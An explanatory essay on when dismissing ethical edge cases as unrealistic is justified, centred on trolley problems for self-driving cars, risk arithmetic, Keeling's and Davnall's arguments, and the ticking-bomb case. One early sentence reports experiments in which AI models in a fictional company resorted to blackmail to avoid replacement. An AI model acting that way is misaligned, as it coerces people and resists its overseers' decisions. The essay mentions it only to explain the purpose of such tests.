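# When Dismissing Ethical Edge Cases as Unrealistic Is Justified, and When It Fails

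## What it means to call an ethical edge case unrealistic

An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what a system's makers designed or tested it for. An edge case is ethical when every available action harms someone or puts someone at risk, and people disagree about who that should be. Engineers often respond that such a case will never happen, or will happen too rarely to deserve attention in the design. This rarity argument is sometimes correct, but "unrealistic" can mean several different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

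The best-known dispute concerns self-driving cars. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. The car's software calculates that braking alone will not slow the car enough for the child to survive. It can keep the car in its lane and hit the child, or steer into the tunnel entrance and kill the passenger. This is a trolley case, an imagined choice between two actions, each certain to harm different people. The name goes back to a 1967 example by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

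Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, gave the usual reply to the trolley problem in 2016, quoted in Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'*. He said the cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother in millions of automated miles. Facing such a choice would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier", so an engineer who wants to save lives should work on avoiding the situation. If a car is already in it, "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'", because the system is most certain about what is directly ahead and controls the car more precisely when braking than when swerving.

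Those few sentences contain more than one argument. The clean record is evidence that the case is rare. The remark about an earlier mistake is a reason to focus design effort on prevention. The advice to brake actually answers the dilemma, because it is a rule for what the car should do however often the case comes up.

People say much the same about tests of AI models. In some experiments, models in a fictional company resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, and critics objected that no ordinary user would create such a scenario. Contrived tests like this are meant to bring out behaviour that ordinary use seldom shows.

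Goodall lists four common criticisms of trolley cases: they pose a false dilemma, fix the outcomes in advance, assume perfect knowledge of the surroundings, and have an unrealistic premise. Goodall finds the last the most troublesome because critics use it to dismiss the ethics of automated driving altogether. It is also the vaguest of the four, since it may mean either that the case cannot occur or that it rarely does.

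### Impossible or merely rare

The blog post *Yikes* responds to an MIT study that asked people about a car whose brakes fail. It claims outright that this will never happen to a robot car, because current designs have two braking systems and the car tests them every time it brakes. A few lines later, it calls complete failure "ridiculously unlikely", which is a weaker claim than impossibility. Redundancy lowers the probability of complete failure, and lowers it less if a single fault can disable both systems.

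Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports a better argument from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. He argues that a car is unlikely to face a trolley case when it is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice, and that at speeds high enough to face one, it is unlikely to have the control to choose. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on anybody's driving record, but its conclusion too is only that trolley cases are unlikely. Keeling's counterexample is a two-lane bridge on which a bus swerves into the car's lane, so the car must either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

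To show that a case is impossible, an engineer has to show that the design or the operating domain (the roads, weather, tasks or users for which a system is approved) excludes it. A shuttle confined to a campus without tunnels will not encounter Goodall's tunnel. Few people can make such a strong claim about cars on public streets. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, according to Streetsblog's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), though a fatal crash need not involve a choice between victims.

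Most dismissals claim only that the situation is rare. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, from the same website as *Yikes*, calls it "ridiculously rare" and says it is on nobody's priority list. Robohub's *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* more carefully says that once automated vehicles are good enough to replace human drivers, choices among victims will, "one hopes, be remarkably rare". In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asks readers how many times they have had to choose which group of people to drive into, and whether any friend or relative ever has. Brooks concludes that since nobody has, the question will not come up for self-driving cars either.

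Memory is poor evidence of how often a rare case occurs. Exposure is how much use a system gets, counted in miles, trips, flights or queries, and frequency is how often a case occurs per unit of exposure. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that the world's vehicles cover 12 trillion miles a year and supposes, for illustration, one trolley case in every 12 billion miles. That makes about 1,000 cases a year, but a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one every million years on average. Brooks's readers would therefore answer "never" whether there were 1,000 cases a year or none, and a test fleet that had driven a few million miles would almost certainly have met none.

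Severity is how much harm follows if the case occurs and the system handles it badly. Suppose it is one death. Expected harm is then the product of all three quantities:

expected harm = frequency × exposure × severity

A rate of one death per 12 billion miles means 1,000 deaths a year across the world's traffic, but only a thousandth of a death a year for one company's fleet that drives 12 million miles annually. So "it hardly ever happens" is little help in judging an edge case unless the speaker also says how many miles are driven.

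An average can also hide how harm is distributed across possible outcomes. Goodall gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is one death, but the most likely toll by far is zero, and all of the expected harm comes from the unlikely meltdown. This is tail risk, the part of total risk that comes from improbable, very harmful outcomes.

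The frequency of a case may change when a system is used in situations that differ from those it was tested in, which is called distribution shift. Suppose the figure of one case per 12 billion miles came from dry roads, and the fleet moves to icy roads where the case occurs once per 12 million miles. If the fleet drives 12 million miles a year, the company should now expect one case a year instead of one in a thousand years.

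Any such count depends on what it includes, and the sources here differ more over definitions than over what happens on roads. Under Keeling's strict definition, the car must choose one of two actions and know the consequences of each, each action must distribute benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and the car must be unable to satisfy all their interests. Since no car knows the consequences for certain, real roads may have no such cases by definition. At the other extreme, *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) treats every junction where a collision is imminent as a trolley problem "in some form", which includes many hazards a car could avoid by stopping. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calls trolley problems extreme and rare but describes ethical dilemmas as common in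 everyday driving, for instance when strict obedience to a traffic rule conflicts with safety or efficiency.

### Simplified, unrecognisable or beside the point

Goodall's other three criticisms accurately describe how a trolley case simplifies a crash. A real car usually has more than two options. The car at the tunnel could swerve as far as the wall allows, and the child might move just enough to survive. Outcomes are also uncertain. According to figures Goodall cites, a drunk passenger is twice as likely to die in a crash as a sober one, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely as a 20-year-old. The software must also choose a lane using estimates, such as 90% confidence that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, 70% that she will run into the road, and 98% that the blind spot is clear.

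Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects self-driving cars to rely on partially observable Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models for acting without a full view of the surroundings. The software assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the action with the best expected reward over the coming steps. It then observes what follows, updates the probabilities and picks again. This process does not contain the single moment of choice, with known results, that a trolley problem presents.

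An imagined case is nearly always simpler than a real one, as anyone can show by comparing it with the sensor log of a real near miss. Pointing this out establishes little, because the ethical question remains without the simplifications. Goodall describes a patent in which a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on one side and a small car on the other, moves closer to the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Nobody faces certain death, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have consented to this transfer of risk. The realistic version of the dilemma is far more common than the idealised one.

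A separate objection concerns what the machine can do. Brooks points out that cars cannot tell nuns from robbers, so they could not apply a rule about whom to spare. Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or maybe thousands of trolley-like episodes in training, and that its designers would have to specify the right answers beforehand. Keeling concedes that this kind of objection is decisive against programs that take trolley cases as input and return permitted actions, since they assume that the car knows how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive. Perception tests can confirm the objection, but only for one feature at a time. A car that cannot judge a stranger's occupation may still distinguish a pedestrian from a parked vehicle, which is enough to apply some moral rules. The objection also weakens as sensors and software improve.

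Finally, calling a case "unrealistic" may mean that no answer to it would change the design. De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez come close to this in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, where they call arguments from such dilemmas "too contrived to be of practical use" and would keep them out of engineering and policy. Supporting the claim requires comparing what the car would be instructed to do under each moral view. One argument from tyre grip concludes that braking in a straight line is the least risky manoeuvre in every version of the dilemma. If that is right, the instructions are the same under every view, and the claim holds however often the case occurs.

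On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The crash began much like Goodall's tunnel case, with the SUV in place of the rock. According to Waymo's *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact, and the company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recorded minor injuries. When the road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation, it asked whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, not whom the car should have hit instead. That favours Chatham's view of where the mistakes happen. But deciding how fast to drive past a school means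 weighing the passenger's time against the children's safety, and a different decision would change the car's design.

### What the car companies write

Chatham and Brooks give their own views. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) compared the position of the industry as a whole with the academic literature. They screened 720 academic records and kept 238 articles, 195 of them theoretical. More than half mention the trolley problem. For the industry, they collected business and technical reports from the previous five years, starting from the 66 companies that held a Californian permit to test self-driving cars in June 2020, and obtained 86 documents from 29 companies. They read these for statements on 21 ethical issues, then checked their reading with a keyword search.

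No company discussed a trolley case in the philosophers' terms. Some wrote of a future without accidents, but Toyota conceded that no automated system is "likely to prevent crashes entirely". The companies instead discussed "edge cases", meaning rare and extreme traffic situations, and the simulations used to test for them. Such situations often begin with something the car cannot see, so companies proposed radar and lower speeds wherever an obstacle blocks the view. Intel wrote that its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless they ran "super-humanly fast".

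Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, came closest to describing a dilemma. The company wrote that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle can put the safety of people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own cargo. Nobody rides in Nuro's vehicle, so the choice between passenger and pedestrian really cannot arise.

The reports are better evidence of the views companies want to present than of what engineers think. Companies write them for investors, customers and regulators, and Martinho and colleagues warn that they may give an exaggerated or shortened account of what a company does about ethics. The sample also leaves out 37 of the 66 permit holders, and every blog post and web page, because the researchers kept only files they could download as PDFs. Companies may also have commercial reasons to stay silent. According to Freewheeling, a Mercedes-Benz executive said in 2016 that the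 company's cars would put their passengers' lives first, and Mercedes retracted the statement a week later after a public backlash. A company that had worked out an answer to the tunnel case would have good reason to keep it out of its reports.

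## Is the case a prediction or a test of a principle?

A person who brings up Goodall's tunnel may be predicting that self-driving cars will get into crashes like this one, and arguing that their makers should prepare for them. Evidence that such crashes almost never happen is then a good reply. But people also use imagined crashes to test principles. If an engineer proposes that a car should always do whatever causes the least harm, a critic can look for a crash in which the least harmful action seems wrong. Such a crash counts against the word "always" even if no car ever has it, so the engineer can't answer the critic by citing how rarely it happens.

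### The missing premise

Keeling calls the usual dismissal the "Not Going to Happen Argument" and writes it out in steps:

- Premise 1: Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when harm to at least one person is unavoidable and someone must choose how to distribute it among people whose interests conflict.
- Premise 2: Automated vehicles will not encounter dilemmas like these.
- Conclusion: Trolley cases are irrelevant to the moral design problem, which is the question of which values a car's decision-making software should reflect.

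Defenders of trolley cases usually attack Premise 2, with examples such as the bus that swerves across the bridge. Keeling grants it for the sake of argument and objects that the conclusion still does not follow. Both premises could be true while trolley cases helped with the design problem in some other way. Ruling that out takes a further premise, which the argument leaves unstated:

- Premise 3: Cases of a given type are relevant to the moral design problem only if automated vehicles will encounter cases of that type.

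Keeling thinks this is false, and compares it to rejecting the ideal gas law because no ideal gas exists, a mistake nobody makes in physics. The law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature (R is a constant). It assumes that the gas's particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. This isn't true of any real gas, but the law is accurate enough for many of them. If the amount and temperature stay the same, halving the volume roughly doubles the pressure. Similarly, an imagined crash can hold everything fixed except one feature, such as whether the car kills someone or lets them die, so that people can judge whether that feature matters.

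The comparison refutes Premise 3, since one useful idealisation is enough to show that a case need not occur to be relevant. But it does not show that trolley cases are a good idealisation. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures because they can check its predictions against measurements of real gases. Nobody can measure the right choice in a real crash, so whether a verdict about a simple case also holds in a messy one has to be argued each time.

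### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling's main example is a reply to *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, in which De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez write that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm, and that trolley dilemmas will not help cars do it better. Keeling agrees that trolley cases are useless for improving a car's ability to avoid harm, but they can test whether harm is the only thing that matters morally in a crash.

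The test begins by comparing Foot's runaway tram, whose driver must decide whether to divert it, with a case in which a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Killing one person causes the least harm in both cases, but most people think the driver may do it and the surgeon may not. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver must kill either one person or five, whereas the surgeon can avoid killing anyone by letting five patients die.

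Keeling moves the test into traffic, because an operating theatre is very different from a road. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, leaving the pedestrians unharmed. A rule of minimising harm requires the car to ram him. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to step in and kill someone is too demanding. If that is right, it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it, and the rule is wrong.

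This argument works against anyone who holds that harm is all that matters. It is less clear that De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez hold that view, since calling something the main safety goal leaves room for exceptions. A single genuine exception refutes "Always minimise harm", but several can be compatible with "In ordinary traffic, minimising harm is a good enough guide", because that principle amounts to a claim that exceptions are few or minor. To refute the weaker principle, a critic has to show that exceptions are common or serious, which makes the driving record relevant again.

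### From certain outcomes to risky ones

In the motorcyclist case, the outcome of each action is known in advance. Nyholm and Smids argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that this makes it different in kind from real driving, because reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. They say the key concepts support different inferences, and a risk of harm is not the same sort of thing as a harm. On this view, a designer could learn little about a 3% chance of injury from a verdict about certain death.

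Keeling replies with the standard model of choice under risk. As in the process Roff describes, the car gives a probability, or credence, cr(ω) to each situation ω that it might be in. Each action would lead to some outcome x in each situation, and a utility function u gives the moral value of that outcome. The car then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility = cr(ω₁) × u(x₁) + cr(ω₂) × u(x₂) + …

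Sensors and prediction software supply the credences, the probabilities assigned to each outcome. Trolley cases inform only the utility function, u, by helping people decide which features make an outcome better or worse. Designers need to decide this whether or not the outcomes are certain, and Keeling sees no point in calculating expected utility before deciding what utility is.

Some invented numbers make the division of labour clearer. Suppose there are five pedestrians, and the car gives a probability p that the motorcyclist will reach them and kill all five if it brakes. Otherwise nobody dies. Ramming him kills him for certain. A car that minimises expected deaths will ram him whenever 5p is greater than 1, which means whenever p is above 20%. If its designers treat killing as three times as bad as allowing a death, it will ram him only when p is above 60%. Keeling's verdict, that the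 car may brake even when p is 100%, implies a weight of at least five. So the imagined case does constrain the software, though it never supplies p. (With fifty pedestrians the same verdict would imply a weight of at least fifty, and fewer people might agree with it.)

The reply is less convincing when the killing is uncertain. Suppose ramming the motorcyclist had only one chance in a thousand of killing him. The formula would divide the objection to killing him by a thousand. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed may doubt that the right weakens in proportion to the odds. But if it did not weaken at all, nobody would be permitted to drive, because every trip carries some chance of killing a stranger. Cases with certain outcomes cannot show how much the right weakens as the risk falls, so Nyholm and Smids have a point here that the model does not answer.

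One remedy is to write the risk into the case. Basl and Behrends note in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that a philosopher can describe a switch with an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or state what the law will do to whoever pulls it. Nyholm and Smids identify legal and moral responsibility as another difference. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) describes how a student often asks whether the person who pushes a bystander in front of the trolley would go to jail, and the teacher answers that the class should set the law aside, which a company whose car has killed somebody cannot do.

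Blame can also change a verdict. Nyholm reports arguments by the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm that a person who created the danger may be liable to bear more of it. If the motorcyclist was racing, some people who thought the car was allowed to brake will now think it should ram him. Keeling replies that the difference between killing and letting die is still relevant when other features are relevant too. That is true, but the reply assumes that the difference keeps roughly the same weight when those features are present. The philosopher Shelly Kagan named this assumption "the additive fallacy" in 1988, arguing that a feature that matters in one pair of cases may matter less, or not at all, in another. Keeling puts the burden of proof on those who think real crashes are radically different. That is reasonable if the claim is only that killing and letting die differ, but much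 less reasonable if the claim gives the difference a precise weight, like the five above.

Even if a principle passes every test, engineers cannot infer from it alone how a car should behave in a crash that resembles the test. Basl and Behrends show this with two programmers who are choosing examples to train a car's software. Both accept, partly because of the trolley case, that they should maximise the number of lives saved. One wants half the training data to consist of unavoidable crashes. The other objects that such crashes are very rare, and that so much data on them could make the car worse at normal driving or even get it into more crashes. If the second programmer is right, leaving those crashes out saves the most lives and so follows the principle, even though the resulting car may swerve into five people to avoid one in a few odd situations. The rarity of such crashes therefore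 matters a great deal to how the programmers should apply the principle, although it was irrelevant to whether they should accept it.

### Reasons to distrust an outlandish case

All of this assumes that people's reactions to imagined cases are evidence about moral principles. R. M. Hare gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thought. In daily life, people rely on simple principles absorbed in childhood, such as not killing and not lying. A good upbringing selects principles that work well in the situations people are likely to meet. Critical thinking, which is slower, examines those principles and settles conflicts between them. A strong reaction to a fantastic case comes from the everyday level, whose principles were not selected for such cases.

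In a real hospital, a surgeon who killed patients for their organs would probably be caught, some of the transplants would fail, and frightened people would stay away from doctors. Anybody well brought up should therefore find the idea appalling, and would still find it appalling in a story that removed those consequences. They would react this way whether or not minimising harm was the correct principle, so their reaction is weak evidence against the principle. Hare allowed fantastic cases in critical thinking, but he did not allow an appeal to gut reactions to settle them.

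Some experimental evidence supports this suspicion. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people reject pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, while a majority accept using a switch to drop him onto the track through a trapdoor. The man dies for the same purpose in both cases, and it is hard to think of a moral reason why the trapdoor should make killing him acceptable.

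*How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (Elster, 2011) separates two objections to far-fetched cases. The first is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant. This is close to Keeling's Premise 3, and Elster also considers it flawed. Elster accepts the second objection, that people cannot apply their moral competence to a case they fail to imagine properly, and that they often fail when the case is outlandish.

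That is a problem even for the skidding motorcyclist case, which describes an ordinary kind of accident. The reader has to imagine knowing for certain that ramming the sliding man will deflect him and save everyone else. Most drivers would doubt that, and their doubt would be a good reason to brake. A reader who says the car may brake could be responding to that doubt rather than to any difference between killing and letting die. Keeling could check by varying the stated odds and asking whether readers' verdicts change.

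Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, objects more to how much attention philosophers have given trolley cases than to any single case. These cases share four features: the consequences are certain, the person choosing is an individual, the victims are identifiable people close by, and the decision happens once. Fried argues that the principles philosophers have drawn from them cannot help with socially useful conduct that puts unidentified people at some risk, which accounts for virtually all harm to others outside crime. A carmaker's position differs in all four ways, because it is a company that sets a policy for a whole fleet, works with probabilities, and does not know who the victims will be.

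Fried's complaint does not undermine Keeling's use of trolley cases to reject principles, since a case can be a counterexample to "always minimise harm" without yielding a theory of risk. The complaint is a stronger objection to using trolley cases to find a principle for engineers to apply.

### When dismissal is right: the ticking bomb

Outside engineering, the most notorious imagined case is the ticking bomb. The police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb that will soon kill thousands of people, and only torture will make him reveal where it is. Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes on war and human rights, conceded in 1978 that he could not deny torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this, but he warned against drawing conclusions from it about real cases. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he attacks the case itself.

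Shue finds two kinds of distortion in the ticking-bomb case. It adds convenient features that real interrogations lack: the police have the right man, he will tell the truth in time, and the torture will remain a rare exception. It also leaves out the organisation that real torture requires to train torturers, employ them and keep them in practice. A government cannot torture even once in the ideal case without such an organisation, which will go on to torture in cases that are not ideal.

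Some people have used the story to argue for just such an institution. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz, for example, proposed that judges issue torture warrants. Whether that is a good idea depends heavily on how often the police hold the right man. If they were right about one prisoner in a hundred, judges would authorize the torture of ninety-nine people who had nothing to reveal for every one who did. "That never happens" is a proper reply here, because the argument for the warrants depends on features of the story that are missing in practice.

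The same story can serve a narrower purpose. According to a review of Uwe Steinhoff's *On the Ethics of Torture*, Steinhoff uses extravagant hypotheticals against absolutism about acts, the view that some acts are wrong in every conceivable situation. One conceivable exception is enough to refute that view, however rare it is. Steinhoff also opposes torture warrants, which is consistent with rejecting absolutism.

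### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Researchers have also used moral dilemmas to benchmark machines. A machine-learning benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for a model's performance on it, such as a set of labeled photographs and the share that a model labels correctly. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake.

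LaCroix's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. People around the world gave nearly 40 million answers about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as the young or the old, passengers or pedestrians. Some of the same researchers proposed using the answers to automate such decisions by a kind of vote. A car's "ethical" score would then measure how closely its choices match the average respondent's. LaCroix objects that this treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Unlike a photograph of a cat, which has a correct label, a dilemma is designed to have no correct answer. It can establish only that if a person's intuitions follow a certain pattern, some principle explains the pattern.

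LaCroix accepts that a car must respond somehow in a trolley-style crash, however seldom one occurs, so this argument does not rely on rarity. LaCroix also does not object to measuring public opinion, as long as researchers know that they are measuring it and do not present the result as a measure of ethics. The danger is that a company could advertise a car as ethical because its behavior matches survey results.

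If dilemmas have no right answers, Keeling's counterexamples are also somewhat weakened. The surgeon case would show that most people reject "always minimise harm", but not that the principle is false. That difference may matter less for design than it seems to. An engineer who wants to keep the principle after hearing the case still has to tell the public that the car would be right to ram the motorcyclist, and explain why. With a benchmark, the engineer can cite a high score instead of giving a reason.

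Rarity is a fair objection to a benchmark when someone uses the score to predict how a car will behave on the road. A car could match the survey's answers on every stylised crash and still be bad at noticing a cyclist in the rain, which it will have to do far more often.

### Telling the two uses apart

*A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) holds that the legitimacy of an imagined case depends mostly on the argument around it, not on how far-fetched it is. This suggests a practical test, which is to ask the person who raised the case which conclusion they would withdraw if everyone agreed it would never happen.

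Someone who says that carmakers should spend money preparing for Goodall's tunnel is making a prediction, and would have to withdraw the claim if such cases never happened. That debate should move on to frequency, exposure and severity. An objection that uses the motorcyclist to show it is wrong always to minimise harm doesn't depend on the case ever happening. Anyone who disagrees with it has to defend ramming the motorcyclist, show that the principle was never meant to cover such a case, or explain why the verdict is unreliable, as Hare and Elster would.

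Many arguments start with a principle and end with a practical recommendation. A further check for these is to list the features that the case assumes, remove each one that the real decision lacks, and see whether the recommendation still follows. The recommendation for torture warrants does not, because the police will not always have the right man. Without certainty, the motorcyclist case still supports the objection to "always minimise harm", but it no longer supports any exact instruction for the car. The company may also reply that its cars brake in such situations anyway, in which case the critic has refuted a principle that the software never followed.

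## Would any answer change the design?

If a company dismisses a crash dilemma because its cars will brake whatever philosophers decide, its reason doesn't depend on the dilemma being rare. Suppose one person thinks a car should save as many people as possible, another thinks it should protect its passengers, and a third thinks it must never steer into a bystander. If braking in a straight line is at least as good as any other option by all three standards, the company can program its cars to brake without deciding who is right.

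This claim is hard to establish, because one reasonable view that favours a different action is enough to refute it. Checking it requires engineering as well as ethics, since it depends on what the car can physically do and what its sensors can detect.

### The argument from tyre grip

Davnall (2019) makes the most detailed case for braking, in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*. She reduces the usual stories to one generic dilemma. A properly serviced car detects an imminent collision and can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. Either way it will hit something, but not another vehicle on the road.

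A car can slow down or turn only by pushing against the road through its tyres. While a tyre rolls, static friction holds the patch of rubber touching the road in place. If braking and steering together need more force than static friction can supply, the tyre starts to slide, and weaker kinetic friction takes over. Davnall explains that braking and steering share this limited static friction, so a car that swerves sharply will either skid or brake less hard than it could.

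An example shows how tight the budget is. Suppose the car is travelling at 40 miles an hour (17.9 metres a second) on a dry road where its tyres can supply an acceleration of 8 m/s² in any direction, and its software takes half a second to react.

reaction distance = 17.9 × 0.5 ≈ 9 metres

braking distance = 17.9² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 20 metres

The car needs about 29 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 18 metres ahead, only 9 metres remain when the brakes come on, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 30 miles an hour. To steer around the pedestrian instead, the car would have to move perhaps 2 metres sideways in the half second it takes to cover those 9 metres. That takes a sideways acceleration of 16 m/s², twice what the tyres can supply, so the car would skid.

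At slightly longer distances the physics is less one-sided. A car that spends all its grip on steering can move 2 metres sideways while travelling about 13 metres forward. So if the pedestrian is between 13 and 20 metres away when the car reacts, it cannot stop in time but could steer round. This gap widens with speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and steering distance only in proportion to it. At 70 miles an hour the figures are about 61 metres for braking and 22 for steering. (The calculation is generous to steering, since it ignores the room a car needs to straighten up again.)

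If the space beside the pedestrian is empty, steering may be better, and there is no dilemma. In Davnall's dilemma, the space is occupied. A car that used all its tires' grip to steer would hit whoever is there at nearly 40 miles an hour, whereas braking would slow it to 24 or less before it reached the pedestrian.

The risk of death rises steeply with speed. Road safety campaigns often say that a pedestrian hit at 40 miles an hour has an 80% chance of dying, and one hit at 30 has an 80% chance of living. Davnall calls this a simplification of many different statistics, though the pattern is robust. On those figures, hitting one person at 40 causes as many expected deaths as hitting four people at 30. A swerve is even more dangerous if the car skids, because it may spin and strike something side-on. According to figures Davnall cites, a driver whose speed changes by 30 miles an hour in a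 crash has a 3% risk of death in a frontal impact and a 25% risk in a side impact.

With five people ahead and one to the side, however, the same campaign figures give 1.0 expected deaths for braking and 0.8 for swerving. Counting the danger of a skid might make braking the safer choice again, but with ten people ahead it might not. So tyre grip alone does not make braking best for someone who wants to minimise deaths.

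Davnall answers that the car could not detect that it was in such a case. Its sensors scan a crowd from the side and cannot count people standing behind one another. Five athletic adults might survive an impact that would kill one frail person, and clothing hides much of the difference. People also move, so if schoolchildren run into the road and the car swerves, they may leap back towards the pavement and into its path. A grass verge may hide a ditch. Facts such as a criminal record would have to come from databases, and because a crash is over in seconds, every car would need to collect them about everyone nearby at all times.

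This argument defeats any rule about criminals and executives, but it is less convincing against rules about the number of people. Distinguishing ten people from one is much easier than judging their health, and a car that has been tracking a group on the pavement may have counted them before they step into the road. Davnall's policy is very well supported when the two groups are similar in size, but it depends on the limits of current sensors when one group is much larger.

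Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches almost the same policy without relying on physics. Six adults run across a road in front of a car that cannot stop. The one in front gets clear of the car's lane, but the other five have misjudged the gap. A seventh has stayed on the pavement because crossing looked unsafe. Lawlor expects even people who would divert the trolley to object to swerving onto the pavement and killing the person who waited. His explanation is that pavements are, and should remain, safe spaces. If cars swerved to save the greater number, people who ran into the road could get a bystander killed.

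Lawlor's rule would cover the case of ten people and one, but someone who believes that a car should always minimise deaths has to reject it. An engineer who adopts the rule has therefore answered the dilemma and can no longer say that the answer makes no difference.

### Cases the argument does not cover

Davnall reasonably limits her solution to a single vehicle. In an example she discusses from Nyholm and Smids, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a car with five passengers. They will probably survive only if the car swerves onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. Braking does little about the truck's momentum, but it lets the car turn more sharply and gives the truck driver more time to recover. Whether to swerve then depends on the truck's path, the width of the road and the height of the kerb, among other things, and Davnall calls the question "absurdly complex".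 Her solution doesn't cover Keeling's bus on the bridge either.

A vehicle behind the car can also make hard braking the wrong choice. Davnall imagines a tarpaulin blowing off a vehicle in the next lane while a large truck follows too closely. An emergency stop would avoid the tarpaulin but risk the truck hitting the car from behind. Judged by outcomes, the car should brake more gently, but to do so it must recognise that the tarpaulin is safe to hit. Davnall fears that cars allowed to make such judgements would sometimes get them wrong. For these cases, she concludes only that an emergency-stop policy is good enough to be worth considering.

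Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that a car seldom faces an unavoidable crash while still having enough control to choose. If this is right, forced choices of any kind should be rare. If the car's systems have failed, the same failure has probably disabled whatever would have made the choice. If everything works and the car is moving slowly, it can choose, but the harms are unequal because hitting a wall might only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might be fatal. Himmelreich presents the two conditions as possibly inconsistent, depending on engineering facts. The calculation above suggests that they can occur together but tend not to, since a car going 40 miles an hour with a pedestrian 13 to 20 metres ahead cannot stop but can still choose.

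Himmelreich offers this to replace the rarity argument, which he thinks is poor. He says that even rare situations will occur in the long run, and engineers have to program the car to do something in them.

De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez put more weight on rarity, arguing in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the dilemmas are rare, hard to detect and hard to act on. Rarity and poor detection are much more damaging together than separately. If there is one trolley case per 12 billion miles, which is Freewheeling's illustrative figure, even a detector that raises a false alarm only once in 100 million miles will raise 120 false alarms for every real case. If the cars respond by braking, most false alarms will only jolt the passengers. If they respond by swerving towards the smaller number of people, they will needlessly endanger someone 120 times for every real case. Emergency systems that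 brake or steer for a human driver already sometimes react to objects that do not exist, as Robohub pointed out in 2015.

A special rule for trolley cases could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, which on almost any moral view would be a reason to leave it out. The false-alarm rate here is invented, so a company using this argument would have to measure its own rate.

In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and colleagues propose a substitute for the dilemmas. When people pass a driving test, they get a licence because we presume their common sense will cover situations the test left out. The researchers think we probably should not presume this of an automated car, so they would test its common sense as part of testing whether it follows the rules of the road. Like the dilemmas, their tests aim to diagnose how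 a driver behaves, but the premises are substantially different. For example, a tester could block the lane with a broken-down van and see whether the car waits forever, crosses the solid centre line when the road is clear, or pulls out in front of a motorcyclist. This kind of situation is common, the car can detect it, and a good response is available.

### The question returns as a statistic

Tests like these make the dilemma unnecessary for many purposes, but crossing a centre line still involves deciding how much risk to impose on the motorcyclist. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) use the example of bull bars to answer the engineers in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, and they restate the argument in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision. Buyers don't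 choose a victim, and most will never hit anyone. But bull bars disproportionately harm pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and many regulators banned them for that reason.

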